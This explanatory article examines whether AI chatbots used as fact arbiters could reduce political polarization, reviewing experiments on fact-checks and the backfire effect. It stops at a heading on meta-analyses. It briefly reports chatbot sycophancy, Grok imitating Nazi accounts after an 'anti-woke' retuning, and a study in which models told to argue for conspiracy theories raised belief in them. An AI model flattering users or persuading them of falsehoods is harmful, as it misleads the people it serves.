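# Would AI fact arbiters reduce political polarization? What research on corrections shows

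## What an AI fact arbiter is and why people expect it to reduce polarization

An AI fact arbiter is an AI system that people on opposing political sides consult, and whose answers they accept, when they disagree about what is factually true. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok already regularly answer such questions. Several writers argued in 2026 that consulting them could undo some of the political polarization they blame on social media, because it would give people who no longer share a newspaper or news programme a common source of facts. This recent argument depends on whether people believe corrections and whether corrected beliefs change their politics, which are older questions about human fact-checkers.

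A dispute from January 2026 illustrates the role of an AI fact arbiter. On January 7, an agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good in her SUV in Minneapolis, and video of the shooting came out the same day. Elon Musk wrote on X, the social network he owns, that she had "tried to run people over". Someone replied by asking Grok, the chatbot built by Musk's own company xAI, whether the video supported his claim. Grok answered that it did not. Dylan Matthews's essay *Pro-social media* opens with this dispute and describes the typical exchange, in which two people see different things in the same phone footage, cannot agree, and ask Grok.

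Another user asked Grok whether the agent had been justified in using lethal force, and the answer was again no. A camera can record which way a car was moving, but whether the force was justified depends on law and on a judgement about what force is reasonable. A fact arbiter in the strict sense answers only questions like the one about the car. When it tells someone that a specific claim is false or misleading, with or without evidence, it issues a correction. A fact-check is a correction that journalists publish.

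### Three kinds of polarization

Polarization can mean a gap in factual beliefs, a gap in political attitudes, or hostility between the parties' supporters, and any of these can change without the others.

The factual gap is the difference between two political sides' average beliefs about the same checkable fact. Rekker and Harteveld (2022), in *Understanding factual belief polarization*, measured it among Dutch voters after the 2021 parliamentary election. They asked people how convinced they were, from 0 to 100 percent, that human activity is the main cause of climate change. They estimated that the voters most opposed to climate measures were 37 percent convinced and those most in favour 91 percent, a gap of 54 points. Attitudes to climate policy accounted for more than 36 percent of the variation in beliefs about the climate. On the study's other two issues, attitudes accounted for much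 less of the variation in beliefs, 2.7 percent for the number of immigrants and below one percent for income inequality.

People can therefore be wrong about a fact without being polarized over it. Of the Dutch respondents, 53 percent overestimated the share of immigrants in the population and 40 percent underestimated it, but their errors were only weakly related to their politics. A fact arbiter could make such people better informed without reducing polarization much, because the political camps already differed little on this question.

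Attitude polarization is the distance between the sides' positions on policies, or between their ratings of politicians. Surveys ask people to place themselves on a scale, for instance from 1 (measures against climate change have gone too far) to 7 (they should go further), and researchers compare the two sides' answers. Scholars still argue over how far ordinary Americans have moved apart. *The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) describes two interpretations of the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. Some scholars conclude that voters have diverged on welfare and cultural issues. Others conclude that voters have sorted themselves into the party that already matched their views, and that those views have not become more extreme.

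Partisan animosity is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, which researchers usually call affective polarization. The standard measure is the feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate a person or group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the Dutch survey, people gave those who held the opposite view on an issue a median rating of 33 degrees. Researchers also ask about trust, or about how someone would feel if a relative married a supporter of the other party. The wording of the questions matters because citizens often dislike the other side's politicians more than its voters, as Erdogan and colleagues note.

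### How researchers test a correction

Most of what is known about the effects of corrections comes from randomized survey experiments. Researchers recruit hundreds or thousands of people and randomly assign some to read a correction of a false claim and the rest to read something unrelated or nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups' average answers that is too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the correction.

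Experiments use different scales, so researchers often divide the difference between the groups' average answers by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. The result is called the standardized effect, or d. Suppose belief in a false rumour averages 50 on a 100-point scale among people who saw no correction and 45 among people who saw one, with a standard deviation of 25. Then d is (45 − 50) / 25 = −0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 58 percent of the corrected group believe the rumour less than the average uncorrected person does, compared with 50 percent if the correction had no effect.

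This design makes a correction look more effective than it would be in everyday life. The experimenter makes sure that participants see it and often measures the outcome minutes later. Outside the survey, people may never see the correction, or may forget it by the following week.

### The 2026 case for depolarization

Matthews calls media "diverging" if they drive people's pictures of reality apart and "converging" if they bring them together. His classic example of a diverging technology is the printing press, which let Lutherans spread their ideas more widely than earlier heretics could and let readers compare texts and notice contradictions between them. His modern example is social media, because each user gets a personalized feed.

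His example of convergence is American network television from the 1950s to the 1990s, when NBC, ABC and CBS shared nearly the whole audience for TV news. Citing Charles Ponce de Leon's history of television news, Matthews writes that in the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at the dinner hour showed one of the three network newscasts. With only three channels competing, each gained little by differing from the others, and all three relied heavily on official sources.

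Matthews thinks language models are more like the networks than like the feed. Companies train them on very similar text, and a model gives much the same answer to anyone who asks it a question without giving much context. He finds that Claude, GPT and Gemini give answers similar to Grok's about the Minneapolis video, with perhaps a few more caveats. He calls his theory provisional, and his main doubt is about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users.

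The television analogy explains the idea well but is fairly poor evidence for it. The historian Stephen Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, tells the same story with more dates. The overlap between the two American parties began to shrink in the 1970s and shrank faster from the 1990s, while the number of national cable networks rose from 82 to 174 in the six years to 1998. But Mihm also grants that the cause of the parties' drift has long been debated, and much besides television changed in those decades. The old consensus also had drawbacks. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South.

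In his March 2026 essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", the philosopher Dan Williams argued that social media shifted influence from experts to the public and that language models shift it back. Chris Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* quotes him as calling the models "a technocratising force". According to the news site Hvylya, Williams connects this idea to Walter Lippmann, the American journalist who proposed a century ago that "intelligence bureaus" should assemble the facts for citizens who could not check them all.

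Williams gives two reasons why people who have stopped listening to experts might listen to a chatbot, in a passage that the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes in an essay republished by Asia Times. A model can answer a person's particular doubt for as long as the person wants to go on, whereas a human expert would run out of time or patience. It also does so politely, so the person does not feel talked down to. Eric Levitz, in Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026), adds that these conversations are mostly private, so people can concede a point to a chatbot without losing face.

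The argument also depends on the answers being accurate, which Williams expects because AI companies have a financial incentive to make them so. These companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence, and a model that produced partisan or false content would be a worse product and a legal risk. Levitz contrasts them with social media companies, which sell attention and lose nothing when a conspiracy theory attracts it. A law firm will not pay for a model that makes up case law, however entertaining the result. Richard Hanania (2026), who makes the case from the right, thinks it is hard to build a political slant into a model without making it worse at other tasks. He cites Musk's attempt at an "anti-woke" Grok, which ended with the model imitating Nazi accounts until Musk abandoned the experiment.

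This incentive matters a lot because persuasive power by itself does not favour the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. The model raised belief when it argued for the theory and lowered belief when it argued against it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Telling the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced its power to promote the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, refused almost entirely to promote them. So the people who build and instruct a model largely decide whether it informs or misleads. The commercial argument applies best to business customers, and Levitz himself worries that a company losing the competition for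 those customers might turn to flattering its users.

Smith reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that Democrats mostly talk politics with other Democrats, whereas a model is trained on writing from both parties, so its answers are closer to the country's average view. If AI persuades people at all, he reasons, it will move them towards the middle.

Williams describes opinions converging on the expert view, while Smith describes them converging on the average view. This difference matters for a fact arbiter. On the Dutch climate question, the scientific consensus lies between 95 and 100 percent, so accepting a truthful verdict would move voters at 91 very little and voters at 37 about 60 points. An answer halfway between the two groups would be easier for both to accept, but it would be wrong. Smith acknowledges in a footnote that a population can come to agree without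 being right.

### The Financial Times analysis

The best-known numbers in the debate come from *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 28, 2026), an article by the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch. He used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy preferences and political beliefs to test how the most widely used chatbots shape conversations on those subjects. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that the responses came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. On average, Grok steered towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered towards the centre-left by similar amounts. All of them moved hardliners on the left and right away from the extremes, even when the chatbot knew the user's leanings. They almost never endorsed conspiracy claims about rigged elections or about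 vaccines and autism.

The users in these conversations were simulated by a language model. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), reports that Burn-Murdoch gave some of them opinions taken from the survey and had them discuss politics with each chatbot. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the user's starting position (80 percent) and the chatbot's response (20 percent).

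The formula in that last step nearly guarantees that users converge. If two users start at 10 and 90 on a 100-point scale and the chatbot's answers sit at 45, the formula moves the users to 17 and 81, which cuts the distance between them by a fifth, from 80 points to 64. The distance would shrink by a fifth wherever the chatbot stood, provided both users got the same answer. If the chatbot leaned a little towards each of them, answering at 35 for the first user and 55 for the second, the distance would still fall to 68.

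Rosen-Birch also objects to the weight. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study published in *Science* in December 2025, but that study measured how far people's views shifted after they talked to models instructed to persuade them. Its results are weak evidence about ordinary chats with a model that isn't trying to change anyone's mind, and they don't justify applying one fixed shift to every user. Nor has anyone shown that a language model playing a voter changes its stated view as a voter would, which is a particular concern because such models tend to be agreeable.

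Burn-Murdoch's test still shows that chatbots' answers on politics are closer to the middle, and to expert opinion, than the views of committed partisans, even when the chatbot knows whom it is talking to. The proposal for AI fact arbiters depends on this, but only experiments on real people can show how they respond. In one such study, which Mihm cites from the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, people who talked politics with chatbots tended to moderate their views. Burn-Murdoch's test also mostly covered policy opinions, so even a perfect version of it would not show what happens when an AI system rules on a disputed fact.

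### The steps from a verdict to less hostility

For an AI fact arbiter to reduce polarization in every sense of the word, several things have to happen in turn:

1. People on both sides meet the verdict.
2. They trust it.
3. They change their belief about the fact in question.
4. The factual gap between the sides narrows, and stays narrower.
5. Their attitudes to policies and politicians follow.
6. They feel less hostility towards the other side.

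Each step on this list can fail separately, though writers on the subject often move from the first to the last within a paragraph. For example, many people may never see an arbiter's verdict. Alex Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, reports Pew Research Center figures showing that half of American adults have used a chatbot, a quarter use one daily, and 42 percent use chatbots to search for information. These figures cover all uses, including recipes and engine trouble, and don't show how many users ask about claims made by their own party. Levitz suspects that chatbots may help people who look for the truth but miss those who absorb politics from whatever is around them, who are arguably the majority.

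Hanania argues that people who rely on a chatbot for homework, diet and travel will also trust it on political questions. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture. A person may be happy to take advice about a leaking car from a source they would reject on an election.

The third and fourth steps are different. If a correction lowers belief in a false rumour by ten points among Democrats and ten points among Republicans, both groups are better informed, but the gap between them is unchanged. Political scientists call this pattern parallel updating. The gap narrows only when the side further from the truth moves more.

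The last two steps assume that factual beliefs shape attitudes and feelings. Rekker and Harteveld give reasons to think that the influence also runs the other way. Someone who opposes immigration may infer that there must be many immigrants without having seen a figure, and someone who despises the other party may dismiss any fact they associate with it. In their Dutch data, the link between attitudes and factual beliefs was strongest among people who felt coldest towards their opponents, but a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first. A courteous conversation with a chatbot might also soften someone's feelings about the other side without changing any factual belief, but that benefit would not come from the chatbot settling facts.

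When the effect has to pass through each step in turn, a weak step limits all the later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that verdicts reach 40% of people on each side, that half of those people trust them, and that the factual gap closes by half among those who do. Across the whole population, the gap then closes by a tenth (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5), and only that change can affect attitudes and, through them, hostility. Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes both sides trust the arbiter equally. If the people who trust it are mostly those whose side it has just agreed with, the gap may hardly close at all.

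## Whether corrections backfire

That calculation assumes that an unwelcome verdict at worst does nothing. Through much of the 2010s, many journalists and researchers feared that telling people a favourite claim was false could make them believe it more strongly, which researchers call the backfire effect. If this effect were common, every ruling by an AI fact arbiter would widen the factual gap, because belief in the false claim would fall on one side and rise on the other.

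### How a correction could strengthen a belief

The idea of a backfire effect is older than the term. Guess and Coppock (2018) point out in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* that a 1944 study of how Americans chose a president noted "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard. Most later researchers tested the explanation that political scientists Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave in *When Corrections Fail*.

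The proposed explanation for backfire is that people judge evidence with a bias towards what they already think. They readily accept facts they like, but look for flaws in unwelcome ones by recalling arguments against them. A supporter of the Iraq war who reads that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction might remember an old report of a weapons find, then think that inspectors make mistakes and that weapons can be driven across a border. Readers who recall enough of these arguments end up with more support for their original belief in mind than before the correction, and state that belief more firmly.

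Nyhan and Reifler expected corrections to backfire mainly among people who are committed to the side the correction hurts and who care about the issue. They expected even those people to accept a correction eventually if the evidence was plentiful and clear.

Psychologists have also proposed that corrections can backfire even when readers have no political motive to reject them. A correction usually has to repeat the false claim, which makes it feel more familiar, and people tend to believe familiar claims. The evidence for this effect is thin. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020), the only clear demonstration is in an unpublished manuscript. People in that study read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine, and half an hour later they misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts.

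### The 2010 paper

Nyhan and Reifler wanted to test corrections as people usually encounter them. Earlier experimenters had told participants the facts directly, which Nyhan and Reifler compared to getting "a correct answer from an omniscient source". Newspaper readers instead see a politician's claim, perhaps followed by a paragraph that contradicts it. So the two wrote mock news articles, using text from real ones where they could, and gave them to undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest.

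In autumn 2005, 130 students read a report of a campaign stop at which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. It quoted him on the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists, which could lead a reader to think that Iraq had such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. A randomly chosen group also read a passage about the Duelfer Report, in which the CIA concluded that Iraq had neither stockpiles nor a programme to produce them at the time. All the students then rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement with a statement that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Saddam hid or destroyed the weapons before US forces arrived.

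Across the whole sample, the correction made no detectable difference. Among conservatives, however, 64 percent of those who saw the correction agreed with the false statement, compared with 32 percent of those who did not. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22 percent without the correction to 13 percent with it. The sample contained only 33 conservatives, so if they were split about evenly between the two groups, the increase amounts to about five students.

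Nyhan and Reifler doubted that distrust of the press explained the conservatives' response. Someone who distrusts a correction should ignore it, but these students had moved further toward the false claim.

In spring 2006 they ran further experiments with 197 students, and randomly labelled the articles as coming from the *New York Times* or FoxNews.com. The label made no difference. One article quoted Bush's claim that his tax cuts had helped to increase government revenue, and the correction to it backfired among conservatives. Agreement that the cuts had raised revenue rose from 36 to 67 percent among the 60 conservatives, and fell from 31 to 28 percent among the other students. Another article repeated the Democrats' claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only limited federal funding for it. That correction worked on centrists and conservatives but did not change liberals'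 views. An experiment on a claim in a Michael Moore film about the war in Afghanistan found no notable effect and was reported in a footnote.

Nyhan and Reifler also repeated the Iraq experiment with a shorter article and a simpler statement to rate. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The researchers suggested that this might be because the Bush administration had begun to distance itself from the weapons as a reason for war, because conservatives now considered the war less important, or because the simpler question left less room for argument.

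The wording probably deserves more weight than they gave it. The 2005 correction mentioned that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy his known chemical stockpiles, and the statement that students then rated ended with him hiding or destroying weapons. A hurried reader could take the correction as support for the statement. The 2006 version dropped both phrases. A reader commenting on Decoherency's *Does backfire effect even exist* (2017) similarly suspected that the long statement mixed a claim about what Iraq possessed with a claim about what happened to it. The tax correction was not blunt either. It conceded "recent increases" in revenue before explaining why revenue was still low.

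The paper drew a fairly careful conclusion but became known for a stronger one. By November 2016 other scholars had cited the paper 462 times, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2016), whose advice to fact-checkers had drawn on it. Polling also seemed to fit the stronger claim, as 51 percent of Republicans still believed in 2015 that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

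### Wood and Porter's search

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter set out to extend the paper. They told Poynter that they had expected to learn which issues caused corrections to backfire among liberals and which among conservatives. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter 2016, published in final form in *Political Behavior* in 2019) reports five experiments with more than 10,100 participants and 52 issues. Participants read misleading statements by politicians of both parties, and some also read a correction with figures from a neutral source. Corrections did not backfire on any issue.

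*The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, quotes the results by ideology. Liberals moved towards the facts by a statistically significant amount on 85 percent of the 52 issues, moderates on 96 percent and conservatives on 83 percent. On the remaining issues, the group's beliefs did not change detectably, so the corrections failed but did not backfire.

An earlier draft reported backfire on one topic, the weapons in Iraq. When Poynter interviewed Wood and Porter in 2016, they had tested 8,100 people on 36 topics. Wood said they could reproduce the backfire with "a convoluted survey item" but not with a simpler one. The final version reports no backfire. The effect that made the 2010 paper famous seems to have depended partly on how the researchers phrased a question.

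Wood and Porter chose conditions in which backfire should be easy to find. They ran experiments during the 2016 presidential primaries and debates, and picked controversial politicians and statements. Critics objected that some corrections addressed what a politician had implied rather than said. For example, Hillary Clinton spoke of an "epidemic of gun violence", and the correction was that gun violence had roughly halved over twenty years. Wood answered that he and Porter had separately tested corrections of literal falsehoods and found people just as responsive.

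Wood and Porter's interpretation is that people did not counterargue because most avoid the mental effort of arguing against a correction, according to Flynn and Li's short summary, which is also titled *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. If that is right, counterarguing could still cause a backfire in a few highly motivated people without changing the average.

Wood and Porter recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Its users are younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general, as readers of the Mind Hacks post pointed out. One reader also asked whether backfire might appear only days later, after people had forgotten the details of a correction. Other researchers have since tested for both possible problems.

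### Evidence on guns, wages and the death penalty

Guess and Coppock say a person backlashes when evidence for a policy makes them view it less favourably than they would have without reading the evidence, or when evidence against it makes them view it more favourably. Nobody can observe one person's attitude both with and without the evidence, so researchers have to compare group averages. If the average moves against the evidence, at least some people must have backlashed, but some may also have backlashed when it moves with the evidence.

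They therefore analysed prior supporters and opponents of each policy separately, since the theories predict backlash among people whose opinion the evidence contradicts. The gun control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Participants saw graphs from an invented academic article linking strict gun laws to either fewer or more gun deaths. Scores on a combined scale of gun policy opinions hardly changed. But when asked directly whether they wanted stricter laws, supporters of gun control who saw graphs linking such laws to more deaths became seven or eight percentage points less likely to say yes, a shift in the direction of the evidence.

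Guess and Coppock recruited participants for two further experiments on Mechanical Turk. According to the paper's *Errata*, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage and 686 read studies of capital punishment. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects went in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of them were statistically significant. Where Guess and Coppock asked participants again at least ten days later, the effects had shrunk but not reversed.

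In an appendix, Guess and Coppock split the samples further by party, ideology, strength of opinion and how much people cared about the issue. One result looked like a weak backlash, among people who said gun control mattered little to them. Nyhan and Reifler's account predicts backfire among those who care most, so this is better read as a chance result of testing many subgroups. It was also no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for the number of comparisons.

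The capital punishment experiment reused materials from a much older study that had done much to persuade psychologists that evidence polarizes people. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper chose 48 Stanford undergraduates, half firmly in favour of the death penalty and half firmly against it. Each read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they do not, along with criticisms of each. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points higher than that of the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Lord, Ross and Lepper called this biased assimilation. Supporters also reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

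That last result has two weaknesses. First, the students estimated their own change, and people may be poor judges of how much their opinions have changed. According to Guess and Coppock, later researchers who repeated the study and measured opinions before and after did not find the camps moving apart. Second, every student read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group to show its effect.

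Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure with 118 people and got the same result, with supporters of the death penalty reporting a shift of 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against. They also randomly assigned other participants to read two studies in favour of deterrence, two against, or other combinations. But those who read two favourable studies rated their belief in deterrence about one point higher on a seven-point scale than those who read two unfavourable ones, and the difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents.

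A reader can think less of a study that contradicts them, and say that it has only confirmed their view, while their answers shift towards the study's findings. Complaints that an AI fact arbiter's verdict is biased are therefore poor evidence that the verdict had no effect.

### How unreliable questions can look like backfire

Several early experiments found a backfire effect that has proved hard to reproduce. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, trace much of it to the survey questions. A question is reliable if the same people give much the same answer when asked it twice. Many questions are not, often because people have no settled view. Someone who has never thought about whether Marmite contains meat might rate their belief that it does at 3 out of 10 today and 6 out of 10 in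 three weeks. If they saw a correction in between, it would appear to have backfired.

To test this, Swire-Thompson and colleagues had 388 people in one experiment and 532 in another rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10, then rate them again three weeks later. Some participants read a correction of about 60 words right after first rating each claim. The rest read none, so their answers showed how much ratings change without corrections. The claims covered topics from Marmite to the gender pay gap, and most of the politically important ones came from Wood and Porter's list.

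Corrections did not reliably backfire for any claim. In the first experiment, about 13 percent of corrected ratings rose by two points or more over the three weeks, compared with 24 percent of ratings from people who had seen no correction. The second experiment showed the same pattern. Apparent backfire was thus about half as common with a correction as without one. The lack of reliable backfire after three weeks is also evidence against the idea that backfire needs time to develop, at least for claims like these.

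The rate of apparent backfire ranged from under 5 percent to over 30 percent across claims. The reliability of the questions explained 37 percent of that variation in the first experiment and 53 percent in the second. The perceived importance of the claims explained none of it that the researchers could detect. Strongly held beliefs did not backfire more often, although the counterarguing account suggests they would. In the second experiment, the claims that people believed least at the start were the most prone to apparent backfire. Drift would produce this pattern, because an answer near the bottom of a scale has more room to rise than to fall.

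Earlier experimenters had made the problem worse by measuring each belief with one question. When researchers average the answers to several questions about the same belief, the random errors partly cancel. In an earlier review of 31 studies, Swire-Thompson and two co-authors found that 81 percent of reported backfires came from single questions, which made up only half of the measures they examined.

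Reliance on subgroups further weakens the evidence for backfire. As far as Swire-Thompson and colleagues know, politically motivated backfire has only ever appeared in part of a sample, and not always the same part. Averages from small groups are noisy, and testing many groups makes false positives more likely. Suppose a correction affects no one, and a researcher checks 15 independent combinations of subgroup and question. If each has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a significant backfire by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁵, or about 32 percent.

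This criticism fits the research literature as a whole better than it fits the 2010 paper. Nyhan and Reifler had predicted which ideological group would resist each correction, and that group moved the wrong way in two of their five experiments, more often than chance would usually produce. But their samples were small, they measured each outcome with one question, and other researchers have struggled to get similar results. Swire-Thompson and colleagues list eight papers that failed to find or reproduce politically motivated backfire. One is Haglin's *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017), a replication of Nyhan and Reifler's work. In vaccine research, *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) repeated an experiment that had found backfire, this time with several questions per outcome, and did not find it again.

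### Nyhan's later position

Nyhan has accepted most of this. He and Reifler ran a further experiment with Wood and Porter, in which correcting a claim by Donald Trump about crime made beliefs more accurate among both his supporters and his opponents. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, calls backfire "extremely rare in practice". He also thinks commentators overstated the 2010 results from the start. He cites ABC News, which told its audience that people ignore or twist any facts that contradict their beliefs.

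Half of Republicans still believed in the Iraqi weapons twelve years after the invasion. He explains this by arguing that corrections often fail to reach the people who need them, that their effects fade, and that politicians and friendly media keep repeating the false claim. False beliefs can therefore persist even if corrections don't strengthen them. For example, when Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 that share had fallen back to its earlier level.

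### Where backfire may still occur

Nyhan's phrase allows for exceptions, and a few results suggest where they might occur. In a 2014 study that Guess and Coppock cite, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues found that correcting a myth about vaccines could make people who were already averse to vaccines less willing to have one. A follow-up study of the flu vaccine found the same. In both cases the intention to get vaccinated fell, which can happen even when people's factual beliefs become more accurate.

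Distrust of the source may also make corrections backfire. One experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) tested people who read a denial without having first met the rumour it denied. One such denial concerned a suggestion that a sports arena had caused a government deficit. When participants had reason to doubt the source, some concluded that the arena probably was to blame. As a group, they relied on the rumour more in their written answers than people who had read no denial, but their answers on rating scales showed no backfire. An arbiter that volunteers corrections of obscure rumours to people who distrust it would risk the same effect.

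Survey panels also include few of the people who seem most likely to show backfire. Swire-Thompson and colleagues did not seek out committed conspiracy theorists, and they note that most of the studies that reported backfire had not sought them out either. Guess and Coppock suspect that evidence might still polarize people where the two sides routinely insult each other. A chatbot's ruling posted under an angry argument on X is closer to that setting than a survey is.

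A milder partisan bias has held up better. People accept a correction more readily when it contradicts the other side. In three of Nyhan and Reifler's five experiments, corrections worked best on people whose politics they suited. Wood told Poynter that his participants were especially happy to accept a fact that let them contradict the other side, and called this "a very reliable finding". The difference was not large in Wood and Porter's data, and it does not appear everywhere. In the gun control experiment, the people who shifted most clearly moved against their own position. But when an arbiter corrects a politician, that politician's supporters usually have the furthest to move, and on Wood's account they also accept the correction less readily.

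## How far a correction moves factual beliefs, and whether it narrows the gap between parties

If corrections seldom backfire, an AI fact arbiter should at least make people's beliefs more accurate. Whether it narrows the gap between the parties' factual beliefs depends on how far each side moves and how long the change lasts. Political scientists tested both during the 2020 American presidential campaign.

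### Fact-checks during the 2020 campaign

*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports eight experiments run with 17,681 participants between September and November 2020. PolitiFact, a non-partisan American fact-checking organisation, shared its readership figures with the researchers each week, and they used these to pick widely read fact-checks of 21 false claims. One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett, Donald Trump's Supreme Court nominee, had once made homophobic remarks. The experiments tested claims an average of 13 days after they first appeared online, while they were still news. Each experiment covered one claim likely to please Republicans, one likely to please Democrats, and one chosen in response to current events.

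For each claim, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The control group saw nothing about the claim. A second group saw the claim in its original form, such as a Facebook post, a video or a "fake news" article. A third group saw the claim and then PolitiFact's fact-check, with its logo and a graphic showing the verdict. Everyone then said how accurate they thought the claim was and how confident they were. The researchers combined the two answers into a scale from 0 (certain the claim is false) to 100 (certain it is true).

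Seeing the false claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points on average. People who also read the fact-check believed the claim 10.5 points less than people who had seen only the claim. Across 24 tests, the fact-check lowered belief by a statistically significant amount in 20 and backfired in none.

Part of the 10.5-point drop only cancelled the belief that the claim had just created. Reading the claim raised belief by 4.3 points, so people who read both the claim and the fact-check ended up about 6 points below the control group, who had read neither. Someone who checks a post right after reading it therefore benefits by 10.5 points, but is only about 6 points better off than if they had never seen the post.

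Some people's beliefs moved much further than others'. Those who enjoy thinking hard, or who did well on a short reasoning test, responded more strongly to the fact-checks and had also spent longer reading them. Coppock and colleagues suspect that attention explains the difference, because a false claim is usually short and simple, while readers of a fact-check have to follow evidence. A chatbot may have an advantage, since people probably read an answer to their own question more closely than an article they are given in a survey, but the experiments did not test this.

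### How long the effect lasts

The researchers questioned participants again at least a week later, and in two of the eight experiments they did so a third time. After a week, 66 percent of the effect remained. After more than two weeks, 50 percent remained, though that figure covers only six claims and fewer people. Both percentages describe the difference from the control group, because there was no uncorrected group to compare with later. The researchers thought it unethical to leave anyone misinformed, so at the end of the first survey they showed the fact-checks to people who had seen only the false claims. If corrected people start out about 6 points below the control group, they are roughly 4 points below it after a week and 3 points below it after more than two.

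Results from other countries are similar. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing the false claims had raised it by less than 0.07. The reduction is about 15 percent of the scale's range, somewhat more than in the American experiments. Porter and Wood found a similar effect, 0.62 points, when they placed corrections in an imitation of Facebook's news feed, as reported in *Political Misinformation and Factual Corrections on the Facebook News Feed*.

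These effects also faded. According to Coppock and colleagues, Porter and Wood recontacted participants in three of the four countries after two weeks. The improvement was still detectable for 11 of 17 issues, and 40 percent of the original effect remained. After the experiments in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, which used the same three conditions, 39 percent of the effect remained.

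In a COVID-19 experiment that Coppock and colleagues cite as an exception, fact-checks had no detectable lasting effect. American and British participants read four fact-checks or four unrelated articles. The fact-checks covered claims that hydroxychloroquine or antibiotics cure the disease, that China made the virus as a weapon, and that a group funded by Bill Gates had patented it. Immediately afterwards, American participants who had read the fact-checks rated the claims about 30 percent less accurate than the comparison group did, and British participants rated them about 45 percent less accurate. By the next survey, about a month later in the United States and two months later in Britain, the researchers could no longer detect any effect. They randomly assigned some participants to read the same fact-checks a second time, but this made the effect neither larger nor longer-lasting. They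 suggested that the volume of pandemic news might have overwhelmed the corrections.

The longer interval may partly explain this, but a correction's effect can also disappear within about two weeks. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (Horvath, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) studied a claim from the 2017 British general election that an influx of EU migrants had put the National Health Service under unprecedented pressure. Some of the 1,841 respondents read an edited fact-check from the British organisation Full Fact. It said that EU immigration had cost the health service an estimated £160 million, but that new technology and better standards of care had cost ten times as much, and inflation and wages eighteen times as much. Belief in the claim fell by 0.19 to 0.30 points on a five-point scale, depending on which source the researchers named. At the follow-up, on average 16 days later, the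 differences from the control group were between −0.02 and 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

This fact-check addressed a causal claim and did not dispute the number of migrants. Someone could accept every figure in it and still feel that they see the effects of immigration at the doctor's surgery, which may be one reason the old belief returned. Many of the questions people would put to an AI fact arbiter are also about causes.

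A longer programme produced a better result. *Estimating Fact-checking's Effects* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2016) followed a representative sample of Americans through the 2014 midterm campaign. Over three short surveys, about half of them read nine recent PolitiFact articles and the others read press releases. After each article, participants answered a simple question about it, and those who answered wrongly had to read it again, up to three times. In a survey after the election, typically about two weeks after the last articles, the fact-check group answered 25 percent of the questions about the fact-checks correctly, compared with 16 percent in the other group. People who already knew more about politics gained 11 percentage points, and those who knew less gained 7.

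Making people reread an article until they understand it is a strong treatment, and few readers do so on their own. Still, it fits the finding that attention matters. A fact arbiter could also offset some of the fading, because people can ask again when they see the claim again. The COVID-19 experiment suggests that asking again would restore the effect each time but not make it last.

### What meta-analyses report

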